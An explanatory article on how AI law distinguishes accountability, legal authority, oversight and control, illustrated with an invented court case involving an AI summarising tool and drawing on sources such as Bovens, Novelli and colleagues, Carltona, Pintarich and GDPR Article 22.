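# Accountability, human authority, oversight and control in the law of AI

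## Four words that AI law uses together

Public bodies, companies and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or compensation. Legislators, judges and officials have responded with rules about the people who work with these systems. These rules usually call for some mix of accountability, human authority, human oversight and human control. All four concern what people must do, or must be able to do, when software has a part in a decision, but they are distinct, and a person can have one without the others.

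Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The accountable party owes this duty to the forum, which is a person or body such as a court, a regulator or a client.

Human authority is the legally recognised power of a particular person or office to make or change a decision. It comes from law and doesn't depend on the holder's skill. A court clerk may know more housing law than the judge and still have no power to rule on a tenancy. In *Human-centred values*, its guidance on AI, the Australian government therefore asks agencies to consider whether a system fits the legislation that "confers authority on a decision-maker". Delegation means passing a task or power to someone else, who then acts in one's place. The law allows only some powers to be delegated.

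Control is the practical ability to shape, limit or stop what a system does, before or while it acts. An engineer who knows which setting to change has control, whether or not they have legal authority to use it. Oversight means watching and reviewing what a system or organisation does in order to detect and correct failures. Many writers use the word more broadly. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, covers systems with and without AI. Its working definition of oversight includes the ability to intervene, which overlaps considerably with control.

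Accountability is different from responsibility and liability, though all three often fall on the same person. Responsibility means having a duty, or deserving blame or credit. Liability is the legal obligation to pay or to suffer a penalty. An employer may be liable for an employee's mistake that no manager could have prevented, and so have to pay without deserving much blame. In many legal systems, judges are accountable for their errors without being liable for them. A party who loses because of an error cannot sue the judge, but the judge must give reasons for the decision, and a higher court can overturn it.

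### A tenant's claim

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A tenant sues a landlord for compensation over a flat with damp walls and no working heating. The tenant's lawyer uses a chatbot to draft the brief, the written argument for the court. The judge, who has forty files that week, uses an AI tool to summarise the papers and draft an order. A software company built the judge's tool, and the court service bought it.

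The lawyer's brief cites a judgment that no court ever gave. The tool's summary puts the tenant's first complaint to the landlord in March, although the letter in the file is dated January. As a result, the draft order leaves out two months of compensation, and the judge signs it.

Most of this story is plausible. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, surveyed member states in October 2025. Of the 33 that replied, 46% reported generative AI in their courts, mostly for summarising documents and other editorial help. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) list help with drafting orders as a suitable use and require a judge to verify that a summary matches the original. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence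 (AI)* (October 2026) states that AI should "support but not replace judicial decision-making".

Both errors are hallucinations, which CEPEJ defines as output not faithfully supported by the model's input or by reference knowledge. The March date contradicts a document the tool was given. The judgment in the brief has no source, and lawyers call such a reference a hallucinated citation. Courts have sanctioned some of the people who filed such citations.

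The judge may have signed because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence, here the letter, shows that it is wrong. EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary in England, which in 2017 introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody, but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This does not prove bias, since the tool may often have been right. The worry is about the cases in which it was wrong and officers followed it anyway.

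Only the judge may decide the tenant's claim. The company wrote the software that produced the figure, but it has no legal power over the tenant's compensation.

The judge can close the tool and read the papers instead, but cannot repair it. The court service can switch it off in every courtroom, and the company can change the model behind it or withdraw the product. These two organisations therefore have the strongest control over the tool, although neither has authority over the case.

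Checking falls to several people, who are able to notice different things. The judge can compare this summary with these papers. The court service is better placed to notice that the tool misreads dates in one file out of fifty, and the company could have found that fault before selling the tool. The landlord's lawyer has a strong incentive to look up the tenant's citations, but not to complain about a misread date that saves the client money.

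The tenant's lawyer owes an explanation to both the court and the client. The judge answers for the decision through written reasons and the possibility of appeal. The company answers to the court service under their contract, and to a regulator where the law provides for one. CEPEJ adds that the State should remain liable for damage from generative AI in the administration of justice, so the tenant would have somebody to claim from even if the organisations blame each other.

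Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the company is the provider of the court's tool and the court service is its deployer. As Baum and Laux (2026) summarise the definitions in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a provider builds or commissions an AI system and then markets it or puts it into service, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. The tenant's lawyer, who uses a chatbot for professional work, is also a deployer, but of a different system. If the court service had commissioned the tool and put it into service itself, it could have been the provider as well.

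The division matters when the two sides bargain over who bears a loss. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and know less about the risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm, a sensible principle that does not always identify one party. The company could have fixed the fault with dates, but only the judge could have caught it on the morning of the order.

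The tool in this example handles one file at a time and waits for the judge to open it. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent told to prepare the week's housing cases might request missing documents, write to the parties, set hearing dates and draft the orders. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes agents as software that can make decisions and work alone or together towards objectives that people have set in advance. (This differs from the older legal meaning of "agent", a person who acts on another's behalf.) As the number of steps grows, it becomes harder to tell at which of them a person made a decision.

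### In, on and over the loop

Much writing about human involvement uses the image of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an output. This vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* gives the common meanings. A human in the loop may need to approve each decision before anyone acts on it, while a human on the loop monitors the system's behaviour in real time.

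Baum and Laux sharpen the distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A human in the loop is a "gate", because the process yields no effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a "switch", because the system produces its output by default and the person can prevent or change it. If the person does not respond, an approval button stops the decision and a short veto period lets it go ahead, although the two can look like similar levels of automation.

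In the tenant's claim, no order exists until the judge signs, so the judge is in the loop. If the court service also set the tool to send out routine deadlines unless the judge objected within a day, the judge would be on the loop for those deadlines. The judge is also on the loop for the summary, which the tool produces unaided and the judge may correct. One person can hold both positions in a single case, so a claim that a system "has a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies the process. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a similar point about a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe it as one system with a human in the loop, or as an automated line with a separate check on it. Either description is defensible, but the managers should state which check they rely on and how it works.

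"Over the loop" is a looser term. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, applies it to an operator who has strategic oversight but not granular control, and who may have less information for deciding whether to intervene. A court official who reads monthly error figures for the summarising tool would fit. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) records that some writers prefer "human in command" for people who decide what a system is for and how their organisation uses it, and "human out of the loop" for a system that runs without direct human input.

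According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), control in the loop is the strongest arrangement but also the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. A judge with forty files is likely to work this way. Supervision over the loop can handle many cases but detects individual harm late. By the time the monthly figures show a problem with dates, the tenant's time to appeal may have run out.

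None of these labels measures how good the human contribution is. A person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop by definition, since nothing happens without the click. Baum and Laux would not yet call that person an overseer, a word they reserve for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

### Duties that nobody can test

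Officials often combine several of the four ideas in one phrase. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set rules for US federal agencies as director of the Office of Management and Budget. One of the memorandum's minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, as listed by the legal news service Mondaq, is to ensure "human oversight, intervention and accountability" in proportion to the risk. An Australian government standard, *Adopt a human-centred approach*, has agencies match "human oversight and control requirements" to the risks they reduce. In Britain, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The accompanying international guardrail is partly about control (AI should do what people want) and partly about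 oversight (people should be able to tell when it is going wrong). People should then be able to "step in", but the announcement does not say who would have the authority to do so.

Specialists do not use these words much more carefully than press releases do. Manheim and Homewood find that oversight and control "are conflated or used interchangeably", including in regulation. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as "a control and safety layer", which defines oversight partly in terms of control. "Meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate that has spread to AI in general, is broader still. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take it to combine understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, but acknowledge that it has no universally accepted definition.

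Vague wording makes it hard to check whether an organisation has complied. Suppose a rule requires the court service to ensure "human oversight" of its summarising tool, and says no more. An inspector could check for a judge's signature on every order, and would find one on the tenant's. Or the inspector could check whether judges have time to open the files, or whether anyone counts the tool's errors. The court service might pass the first test and fail the others, and the rule would not settle which it had to pass. EDPS warns that unclear or insufficiently detailed obligations weaken the safeguards for everyone concerned, including the people the decisions affect. There is also an incentive to leave obligations vague. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the charge that oversight policies create a loophole through which agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

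A joint committee of the British Parliament wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful human involvement, the legal test of whether a person really took part in a decision or only approved a machine's output. The committee wants a reviewer with enough information and independence to reach their own view. Crick (2026), a chief scientific adviser in the UK government who was writing in a personal capacity, discusses this passage in *Human rights in the loop* and adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Information and independence make for good oversight, permission is a matter of authority, and practical power is control.

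Once the four words are distinguished, each duty can be tested separately. For authority, the inspector looks up the law that empowers this judge to make this order. For control, the inspector asks the court service to withdraw the tool and times how long that takes. For oversight, the inspector puts known errors into a sample of summaries and counts how many the judges find. For accountability, the inspector traces a complaint to see who had to explain the error, to whom, and what followed. The definitions do not set a pass mark for these tests, and Baum and Laux concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". A court service that learned that its judges caught seven in ten planted errors would have a figure to defend, but it would still have to decide whether that figure was acceptable.

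## Accountability: a duty to answer to someone who can judge

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of the European Union's institutions, defines accountability as a relationship in which one party owes an explanation to a forum that can question it, judge it and attach consequences. The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made property holders give a count of what they owned. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now call their rulers to account.

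The definition excludes transparency, orders and financial incentives. If the company that built the judge's summarising tool publishes a report on the tool's performance, the company is being transparent, but readers cannot make it answer to them. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, because a forum needs information, but not as a form of it. He treats accountability as one of several forms of control, in the broad sense of power over someone else's conduct. Instructing the company to fix the tool's handling of dates is another form of control, while the court service holds the company to account by summoning it to explain why the dates went wrong.

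Scholars disagree about whether a forum must be able to impose sanctions. Bovens thinks it must, even if it never imposes any, since otherwise the accountable party is only passing on information. But the definition uses the milder word "consequences". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress, and a forum may also approve of what it hears. Consequences can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

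Lindberg, who counted well over 100 sub-types and usages of accountability in the literature, dismisses the terms "an actor and a forum" as reinventing the wheel, and objects that they blur the difference between accountability and other limits on a person's power. But Bovens does mark that difference with the duty to explain. A budget cut, for example, is not accountability in his sense, because it limits what an agency can do without requiring anyone to justify anything.

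### Delegation comes first

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) starts from Bovens's relation and adds the delegation that usually precedes it. Someone, called the principal, delegates a task or a power to another, and accountability counterbalances that delegation. The tenant engaged the lawyer to argue the claim, the state gave the judge the power to decide it, and the court service hired the company to supply a tool. One can therefore begin to work out who owes an explanation by asking who delegated what to whom.

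The principal and the forum may be different people. The tenant's lawyer answers to the tenant, who delegated the case, and also to the court, which did not. Bovens likewise says that the power of courts and disciplinary bodies to demand an account rests on laws and regulations. Novelli and colleagues treat principal and forum as one for simplicity and say that their argument doesn't depend on it. The difference matters in litigation because a client may be happy with a brief that the court finds unacceptable.

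Whoever hands a task to software keeps the duty to explain. In Novelli and colleagues' example of a loan, the bank that uses the AI system is the accountable party, and the customer is the forum. Similarly, even if a tool drafts every word of a court order, the judge was given the power to decide and has to give reasons.

Novelli and colleagues set three conditions without which the relation cannot exist:

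- **Recognition of authority.** The tenant accepts that the lawyer may act on the tenant's behalf, and the lawyer accepts that others will judge the result. They must also accept the standards and procedures as legitimate. Otherwise any report the lawyer makes is a favour.
- **Interrogation.** The accountable party must be open to questions from outside. This separates accountability from moral responsibility, which a person can feel in private.
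- **Limitation of power.** The forum must be able to monitor and evaluate how the accountable party uses the delegated power, so that the party cannot use it arbitrarily.

A software contract can easily fail the condition of interrogation. Suppose the company treats its test results as trade secrets. The court service can complain about the misread dates, and perhaps stop paying, but it has no way to question the company's account of what went wrong.

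### Seven questions about the tenant's claim

Accountability also needs content, which Novelli and colleagues divide into seven features, each with a question attached. Context comes first, because without it one cannot identify the parties or what they must explain. The table answers the questions for three people or organisations in the tenant's claim. (Novelli and colleagues call the accountable party the "agent".)

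| Feature | Tenant's lawyer | Judge | Company that made the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: what for? | Representing a client in court | Deciding a legal claim | Supplying AI software to courts |
| Range: about what? | The brief and the judgments it cites | The order, including the two missing months | Design, testing and maintenance of the tool |
| Accountable party: who? | The lawyer, as an individual | The judge who signed | The company, as a corporate body |
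| Forum: to whom? | The court, the client, a disciplinary body | A higher court | The court service, and a regulator where the law provides for one |
| Standard: according to what? | Procedural rules and professional duties | The law and the evidence in the file | The contract, legal requirements, technical accuracy |
| Process: how? | A demand for an explanation, or a complaint | Written reasons and appeal | Audit, contract review, inspection |
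| Implications: what follows? | Sanctions, discipline, loss of the client | A corrected or overturned order | Repairs, penalties, loss of the contract |

Only the lawyer has to answer to the tenant. The company's tool cost the tenant two months of compensation, but the company owes its explanations to the court service. Novelli and colleagues also allow for "decision-subjects", the people who bear the consequences of what an AI system does, to demand an account themselves. Whether they can do so in practice depends on the law.

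The court service would need its own column, since it chose the tool and gave it to judges. Its range would cover deployment, meaning the use, monitoring and maintenance of the system, while the company's covers mostly design and development. Novelli and colleagues insist on examining people and technology together here. The same tool may work well for a judge with five files and badly for one with forty, and an audit of the software alone would miss that difference.

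### Oversight as a goal of accountability

Legislators want different things from accountability, and Novelli and colleagues find four goals in the literature. *Compliance* means binding the accountable party to legal and ethical standards, for instance by making the company meet an accuracy requirement before it sells the tool. *Report* means recording conduct properly so that the accountable party can explain and justify it, as a judge does in written reasons. *Oversight* means examining information, obtaining evidence and evaluating conduct. *Enforcement* means deciding what consequences the accountable party must bear.

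Here, oversight of the tool's summaries is also meant to let a forum evaluate the people who built, bought and used the tool. If a judge notices the wrong date and corrects it without telling anyone, the judge has overseen the tool in the ordinary sense, and the tenant gets the full sum. But the company never has to explain the fault, and a colleague with less time may face the same mistake next week. The judge is also subject to oversight, because a higher court can review the order. Novelli and colleagues expect such layers to overlap, for example an internal audit alongside judicial review. Their "oversight" also includes a forum's control over decisions before anyone makes them, so it covers more than watching and reviewing, as does the European Data Protection Supervisor's.

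A legislator can pursue some of the goals of accountability and neglect others. Novelli and colleagues still count the result as accountability, but of a surrogate kind. For example, organisations may have to report at the international level even though no central government can punish them. Conversely, people sometimes call a person "accountable" and mean only that somebody can penalise them, whether or not anyone has asked for an explanation.

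The choice of goal affects what a law must specify. A law aimed at compliance deals mainly with the duties of designers and developers, while one aimed at oversight must define the overseer's competence and powers. Novelli and colleagues recommend compliance where legislators want to spread common values, the goals of report and oversight where they want to build trust, and enforcement where they want to distribute the costs of harm. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, they found growing agreement in the EU on general values such as fairness and privacy, but the rules on oversight and enforcement were "still quite undefined".

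### A virtue and a mechanism

"Accountable" is also a word of praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality of a person or an organisation, close to a sense of responsibility and a willingness to act openly and fairly. A lawyer shows it by looking up every citation a chatbot supplies, although neither the court nor the client would ever ask. The mechanism is an arrangement through which a forum can hold someone to account after the fact, as when a judge orders a careless lawyer to explain why they cited a judgment that a chatbot invented.

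People disagree about what makes someone accountable in the sense of a virtue, and the standards vary by role. In most European parliamentary systems, politicians are expected to respond to parliament and the media, while civil servants are expected to be loyal and stay out of public view. The word is popular despite being vague. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, who found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, though in most of those bills the word rarely appeared again.

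The distinction also changes what counts as a failure. Someone who studies accountability as a virtue looks for bad conduct, such as a lawyer's failure to check, while someone who studies it as a mechanism looks for a missing or broken arrangement, such as a court service with no procedure for complaints about its tool. Bovens regards the two as complementary. A forum cannot judge without some idea of good conduct, and promises of good conduct mean little if nobody can be held to them.

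Novelli and colleagues similarly distinguished proactive accountability, which sets requirements before anything happens, from reactive accountability, which begins with an event and leads to explanations and consequences. They saw the proactive kind as closer to a virtue, and expected the reactive kind to prevail in the EU as legislators turned general principles into specific rules. Bovens's mechanism is retrospective by definition, so Bovens would often classify checks on a product before it reaches the market as control, even where policymakers call them accountability. But Bovens accepts that the line between accountability and control is thin, because people who expect to answer for their conduct adjust it in advance.

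Novelli and colleagues also write that proactive accountability is a virtue that AI systems "must acquire". This wording is confusing, because a system cannot owe anyone an explanation or pay a fine, even if its developer builds it to keep good logs. The people and organisations around it have to provide the explanation and pay the fine.

### Many hands and many eyes

Several people had a part in the misread date. Engineers at the company built and tested the tool, an official at the court service bought it, somebody loaded the tenant's papers, and the judge signed. An outsider will struggle to establish who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" in large organisations, where the problem is worse because staff inherit rules from their predecessors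 and leave before their own decisions take effect.

Opaque software adds to the difficulty. Novelli and colleagues point out that if an AI system discriminates, the cause may be biased training data, a bug, a programmer's error, misuse, existing social discrimination, or a combination of these. When responsibility is spread this widely, nobody may feel obliged to prevent the harm.

Bovens sets out four strategies for a forum in this position:

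- **Corporate:** hold the organisation to account as a single body, without working out which official did what.
- **Hierarchical:** start with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates internally.
- **Collective:** hold any member personally accountable for what the whole organisation did.
- **Individual:** judge each person by their own contribution.

The corporate strategy is practical, and courts often follow it. The collective strategy is quick but hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt, except perhaps in a small body such as a cabinet. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate, and disciplinary tribunals apply it to doctors. However, it requires the forum to establish facts that are hard to determine when many people were involved.

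The tenant's claim mixes these strategies. The lawyer and the judge answer as individuals, and the company answers as an organisation. A fault that began in the company's software may therefore first appear to be the judge's mistake, because the judge's name is on the order.

The problem of many eyes is the reverse difficulty, in which one accountable party faces several forums that apply different criteria. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and public bodies may answer to all of them. A ministry might ask the court service why cases take so long, auditors might ask what the tool costs, and litigants might ask why nobody checked the dates. More checking would please the litigants but lengthen the delays. Novelli and colleagues warn that institutions that manage these problems badly may create either a gap, in which no one answers at all, or a surplus,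 in which procedures pile up inefficiently.

### What the official definitions leave out

Policymakers rarely specify every part of the accountability relation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable, according to their role and the context, for the systems' "proper functioning". They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries.

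In explaining its choice of word, the OECD associates accountability with an expectation that guides people's conduct and allows them to give reasons for it, and reserves adverse legal implications for "liability". It also warns that the terms' meanings vary across languages, and Bovens notes that several languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no exact equivalent of "accountability". But the principle does not specify who may make the inquiries. The company could therefore choose its own forum by deciding which questions about its tool deserved a reply, and still claim to respect the principle.

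*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of a trustworthy system and states that "accountability presupposes transparency", but it defines only transparency. NIST connects transparency with redress for people harmed by incorrect outputs, and advises developers and deployers to adjust their accountability practices when life or liberty is at stake. It does not say who would question them or what would happen if they answered badly. NIST is revising the whole framework, so the text may change. The known instructions for the revision, from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

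An expert group appointed by the European Commission went further in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). Its glossary ties accountability to responsibility for one's actions and the ability to explain one's "aims, motivations, and reasons". The questions for developers and deployers include much of the relation Bovens describes, covering audits by independent third parties, channels for reporting risks, and redress for people who suffer harm. However, the list is a self-assessment, and the Insight Centre's instructions for an online version, *How to complete ALTAI*, state that the results are confidential and available only to the user. An organisation can thus complete the section on accountability without answering to anyone. The glossary also cites technology firms that decline to invest in facial recognition for ethical reasons as an example of accountability without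 legal consequences, which in Bovens's terms is accountability as a virtue but not as a mechanism.

Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. As Novelli and colleagues quote it, the controller must be responsible for, and "able to demonstrate compliance with", principles such as fairness, transparency and accuracy. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Article 5(2) does not name a forum, but other parts of the GDPR provide for supervisory authorities that can investigate and impose fines. To demonstrate compliance, the organisation has to show that it kept the rules, whereas a forum in Bovens's sense can also ask why it chose this tool, or whether it should have used one at all. The duty also covers only personal data, so an invented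 judgment in a lawyer's brief may fall outside it.

### Records that nobody reads

These texts rely heavily on documentation, and an organisation can produce a great deal of it without any forum ever reading it. Bovens reports a similar problem in public administration, an "accountability trap" in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at meeting their forums' requirements without necessarily doing their work any better. Other scholars argue that adding accountability arrangements doesn't necessarily improve government, and that too many discourage innovation. This research was not about AI, but the same problem could arise there. For example, a court service that must prove its judges verify every AI-generated summary might add a box for them to tick, and could collect thousands of ticked boxes without knowing whether the judges had checked the summaries.

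By Bovens's definition, a log that nobody can demand to see and ask questions about does not make anyone accountable, however complete it is. The remedy is to give someone the right to see the log and a reason to look, not to abolish it. A log can also be useful without regular readers. When the tenant appeals, a log of what the tool received could show whether it misread the January letter or never had it. Without that log, the company and the court service could each blame the other. People may also be more careful if they believe that someone might ask to see the log.

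Bovens describes a set of questions that researchers at Utrecht University use to find out whether a forum holds anyone to account in practice: whether it received enough information in time, whether it questioned the accountable party, and whether there were any consequences. One of these researchers, Thomas Schillemans, studied the supervisory boards of independent public agencies. The boards received the major policy documents while they could still influence decisions, and they asked difficult questions, which the directors took seriously. But the boards often "went native" and provided few checks on the agencies.

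Close contact had apparently made the boards good at understanding what they read but weak at judging it. By contrast, an opponent in a lawsuit, such as the landlord's lawyer, knows little about how the tenant's lawyer works but has every reason to find fault.

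## Human authority: who may decide, and whether the power can be passed on

A forum that examines a decision often asks first whether the person who made it had the power to do so. That power comes from law, not from skill or control of a system. If a statute gives a minister the power to grant visas, a new minister who knows nothing about immigration can grant one on the first day in office.

Few office-holders could make every decision themselves. The rules on delegating this work are much older than computers, and courts are only beginning to apply them to software.

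### Handing a power to someone else

The general rule is that a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). If a statute gives a committee the power to grant licences, the committee can't leave the choice to its clerk. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explained in *AI and Public Law* that after an improper delegation the designated person does not in fact decide, and may escape accountability that is properly theirs.

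The rule is only a presumption, because a statute can permit delegation expressly or by implication. Australia's Commissioner of Taxation, for example, can waive interest on tax debts and delegates that power to Deputy Commissioners. Individual officers then exercise it in the Deputy Commissioners' names.

Taking advice is not delegation, but it can easily become delegation. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), one of the English cases that Sales cites, a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. An official who always follows a risk score is in a similar position to the housing minister.

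British central government relies on a different rule for its own staff. In 1943 the owners of a food factory, Carltona Ltd, challenged a wartime order to requisition it, arguing that an official, not the minister, had considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the order, reasoning that ministers have far too many functions to perform in person, so officials may act in their name. In later descriptions of this *Carltona* principle, collected by the barristers' chambers FTB (2020), the official acts as the minister's "alter ego" rather than under a delegated power. The official's decision is therefore constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister is responsible for it.

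Parliament can displace the principle by requiring a minister to act in person, though it does not always do so clearly. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that only the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland could order the detention of a suspected terrorist without trial. A junior minister had authorised the detention of the Irish republican Gerry Adams in the 1970s. The detention was therefore unlawful, and the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from it. Lord Kerr's judgment cast doubt on *Carltona* more generally, but Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona*, considers the result consistent with earlier cases and unlikely to have far-reaching consequences. (A judge's power to decide a case is more personal still.)

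In *Davis* (2023), the High Court of Australia considered how far officials may help with a power that the minister must exercise personally. As Daly recounts, two people had asked the immigration minister to replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one, but low-level officials screened out the requests and the minister never saw them. The court held that the officials had exceeded their powers by judging a question of public interest that the statute reserved to the minister. *Davis* did not concern software, but the reasoning could apply to a program that forwards only promising requests to the minister and disposes of the rest itself.

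Sales warns against assuming that *Carltona* extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person covers "delegation" to a machine. Legislators rarely had such systems in mind. A public body should therefore ask, before it adopts one, whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. Sales sees little difficulty where an official actively decides with AI as an aid, like a calculator or a manual, but sees doubt where no official takes part in the individual case.

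There is a reasonable argument for extending *Carltona* anyway, because the Court of Appeal's practical reason, that ministers cannot do everything, applies to a department with a million claims as much as it did to wartime requisitions. But the principle also assumes that officials can exercise judgement on the minister's behalf and explain their decisions if the minister asks. If a department cannot find out why its system refused a claim, it cannot give that explanation, and part of what made the arrangement acceptable in 1943 is missing.

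### Statutes that let a computer decide

Legislators can remove the doubt by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions that the Secretary of State would otherwise make, if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Migration Act 1958 treats the decisions of an approved computer program as the minister's own, and its Business Names Registration Act 2011 has a similar provision for the agency that registers business names.

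Under these statutes the authority stays with the office, and the law treats the computer's output as the office's decision. A claimant who wants to challenge a refusal therefore knows whom to challenge, though the official who legally made the decision may never have heard of the case.

Such a provision also does not make a program suitable for every kind of decision. Where a statute gives an official discretion, administrative law requires the official to consider each case on its merits and to depart from general policy where the facts justify it. Sales points out that a case may always involve relevant circumstances that the system wasn't trained to handle, and that the official must not refuse to consider them. Sales therefore thinks it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it. One alternative is to use AI for triage, flagging cases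 for a human to examine more closely. After *Davis*, an Australian agency that did this would need to ask what happens to the cases that the system doesn't flag.

### The letter that Mr Celantano did not read

Without a statute of this kind, a court may have to determine whether a computer-generated document records a decision. The best-known example is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest.

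The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who discussed it with Pintarich by phone. Celantano noted that the tax was payable in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that he had not read. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The tax office still went on to demand about A$345,000 in interest. It later described the letter as an error, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

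All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, to mean that payment would settle the whole account, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached a conclusion only about the arrangement for paying the tax. Nobody had decided to waive the interest, so no earlier decision prevented the tax office from refusing most of Pintarich's request in 2016.

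Celantano had also misunderstood his own authority. He believed he could not waive more than A$75,000, the ceiling an internal policy set for officers of his rank. His legal power had no limit, and by the end of the case neither side disputed this. The mistake did not reduce his authority, but it was evidence about his state of mind, because an officer who thinks a superior must decide a matter is unlikely to have decided it himself.

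Justice Kerr, in dissent, would have asked whether Celantano was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but a letter from an authorised officer about the request assigned to him passed it, even though he had not checked the text. Kerr compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it unread. Kerr thought nobody could safely rely on such a letter, as the bank had relied on this one, if officials could disown it by pointing to what they had privately intended.

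The judges also disagreed about the source of the majority's test. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces it to *Semunigus*, a case about a refugee tribunal. The tribunal member had clearly made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his decision became final. Kerr accepted that the *Semunigus* test describes how people usually decide, but thought it might soon be "an artefact of the past" because government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

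The majority's test is workable when a person handles the file and a machine only writes the letter, as happened here. It is much harder to apply to a system that works alone. If a decision needs a human mental process, such a system makes no decisions unless a statute provides that it does. An agency could then disown a grant it regretted, and a person refused by the system might have no "decision" for a court to review. The majority thought situations like Pintarich's would seldom arise. Kerr doubted it, and the spread of automation since 2018 supports his doubt.

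Kerr's approach also has a drawback, since it can hold a public body to a clerical error worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The drawback is smaller than it looks, because the tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision but that the mistake behind it made it invalid. It chose not to. The High Court refused leave to appeal, so the majority's reasoning stands.

### How data protection law looks for a human

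In *Pintarich* the citizen wanted to hold the state to a machine's output. More often people want protection from such output, and data protection law gives them some, depending on whether a human really took part in the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The refusal of a loan is the standard example. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the provision as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

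Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one employee's click were enough to make a decision human, any organisation could easily avoid the article. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in joint guidelines that they revised in 2018, under which a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, for example, the guidelines still treat the decision as solely automated.

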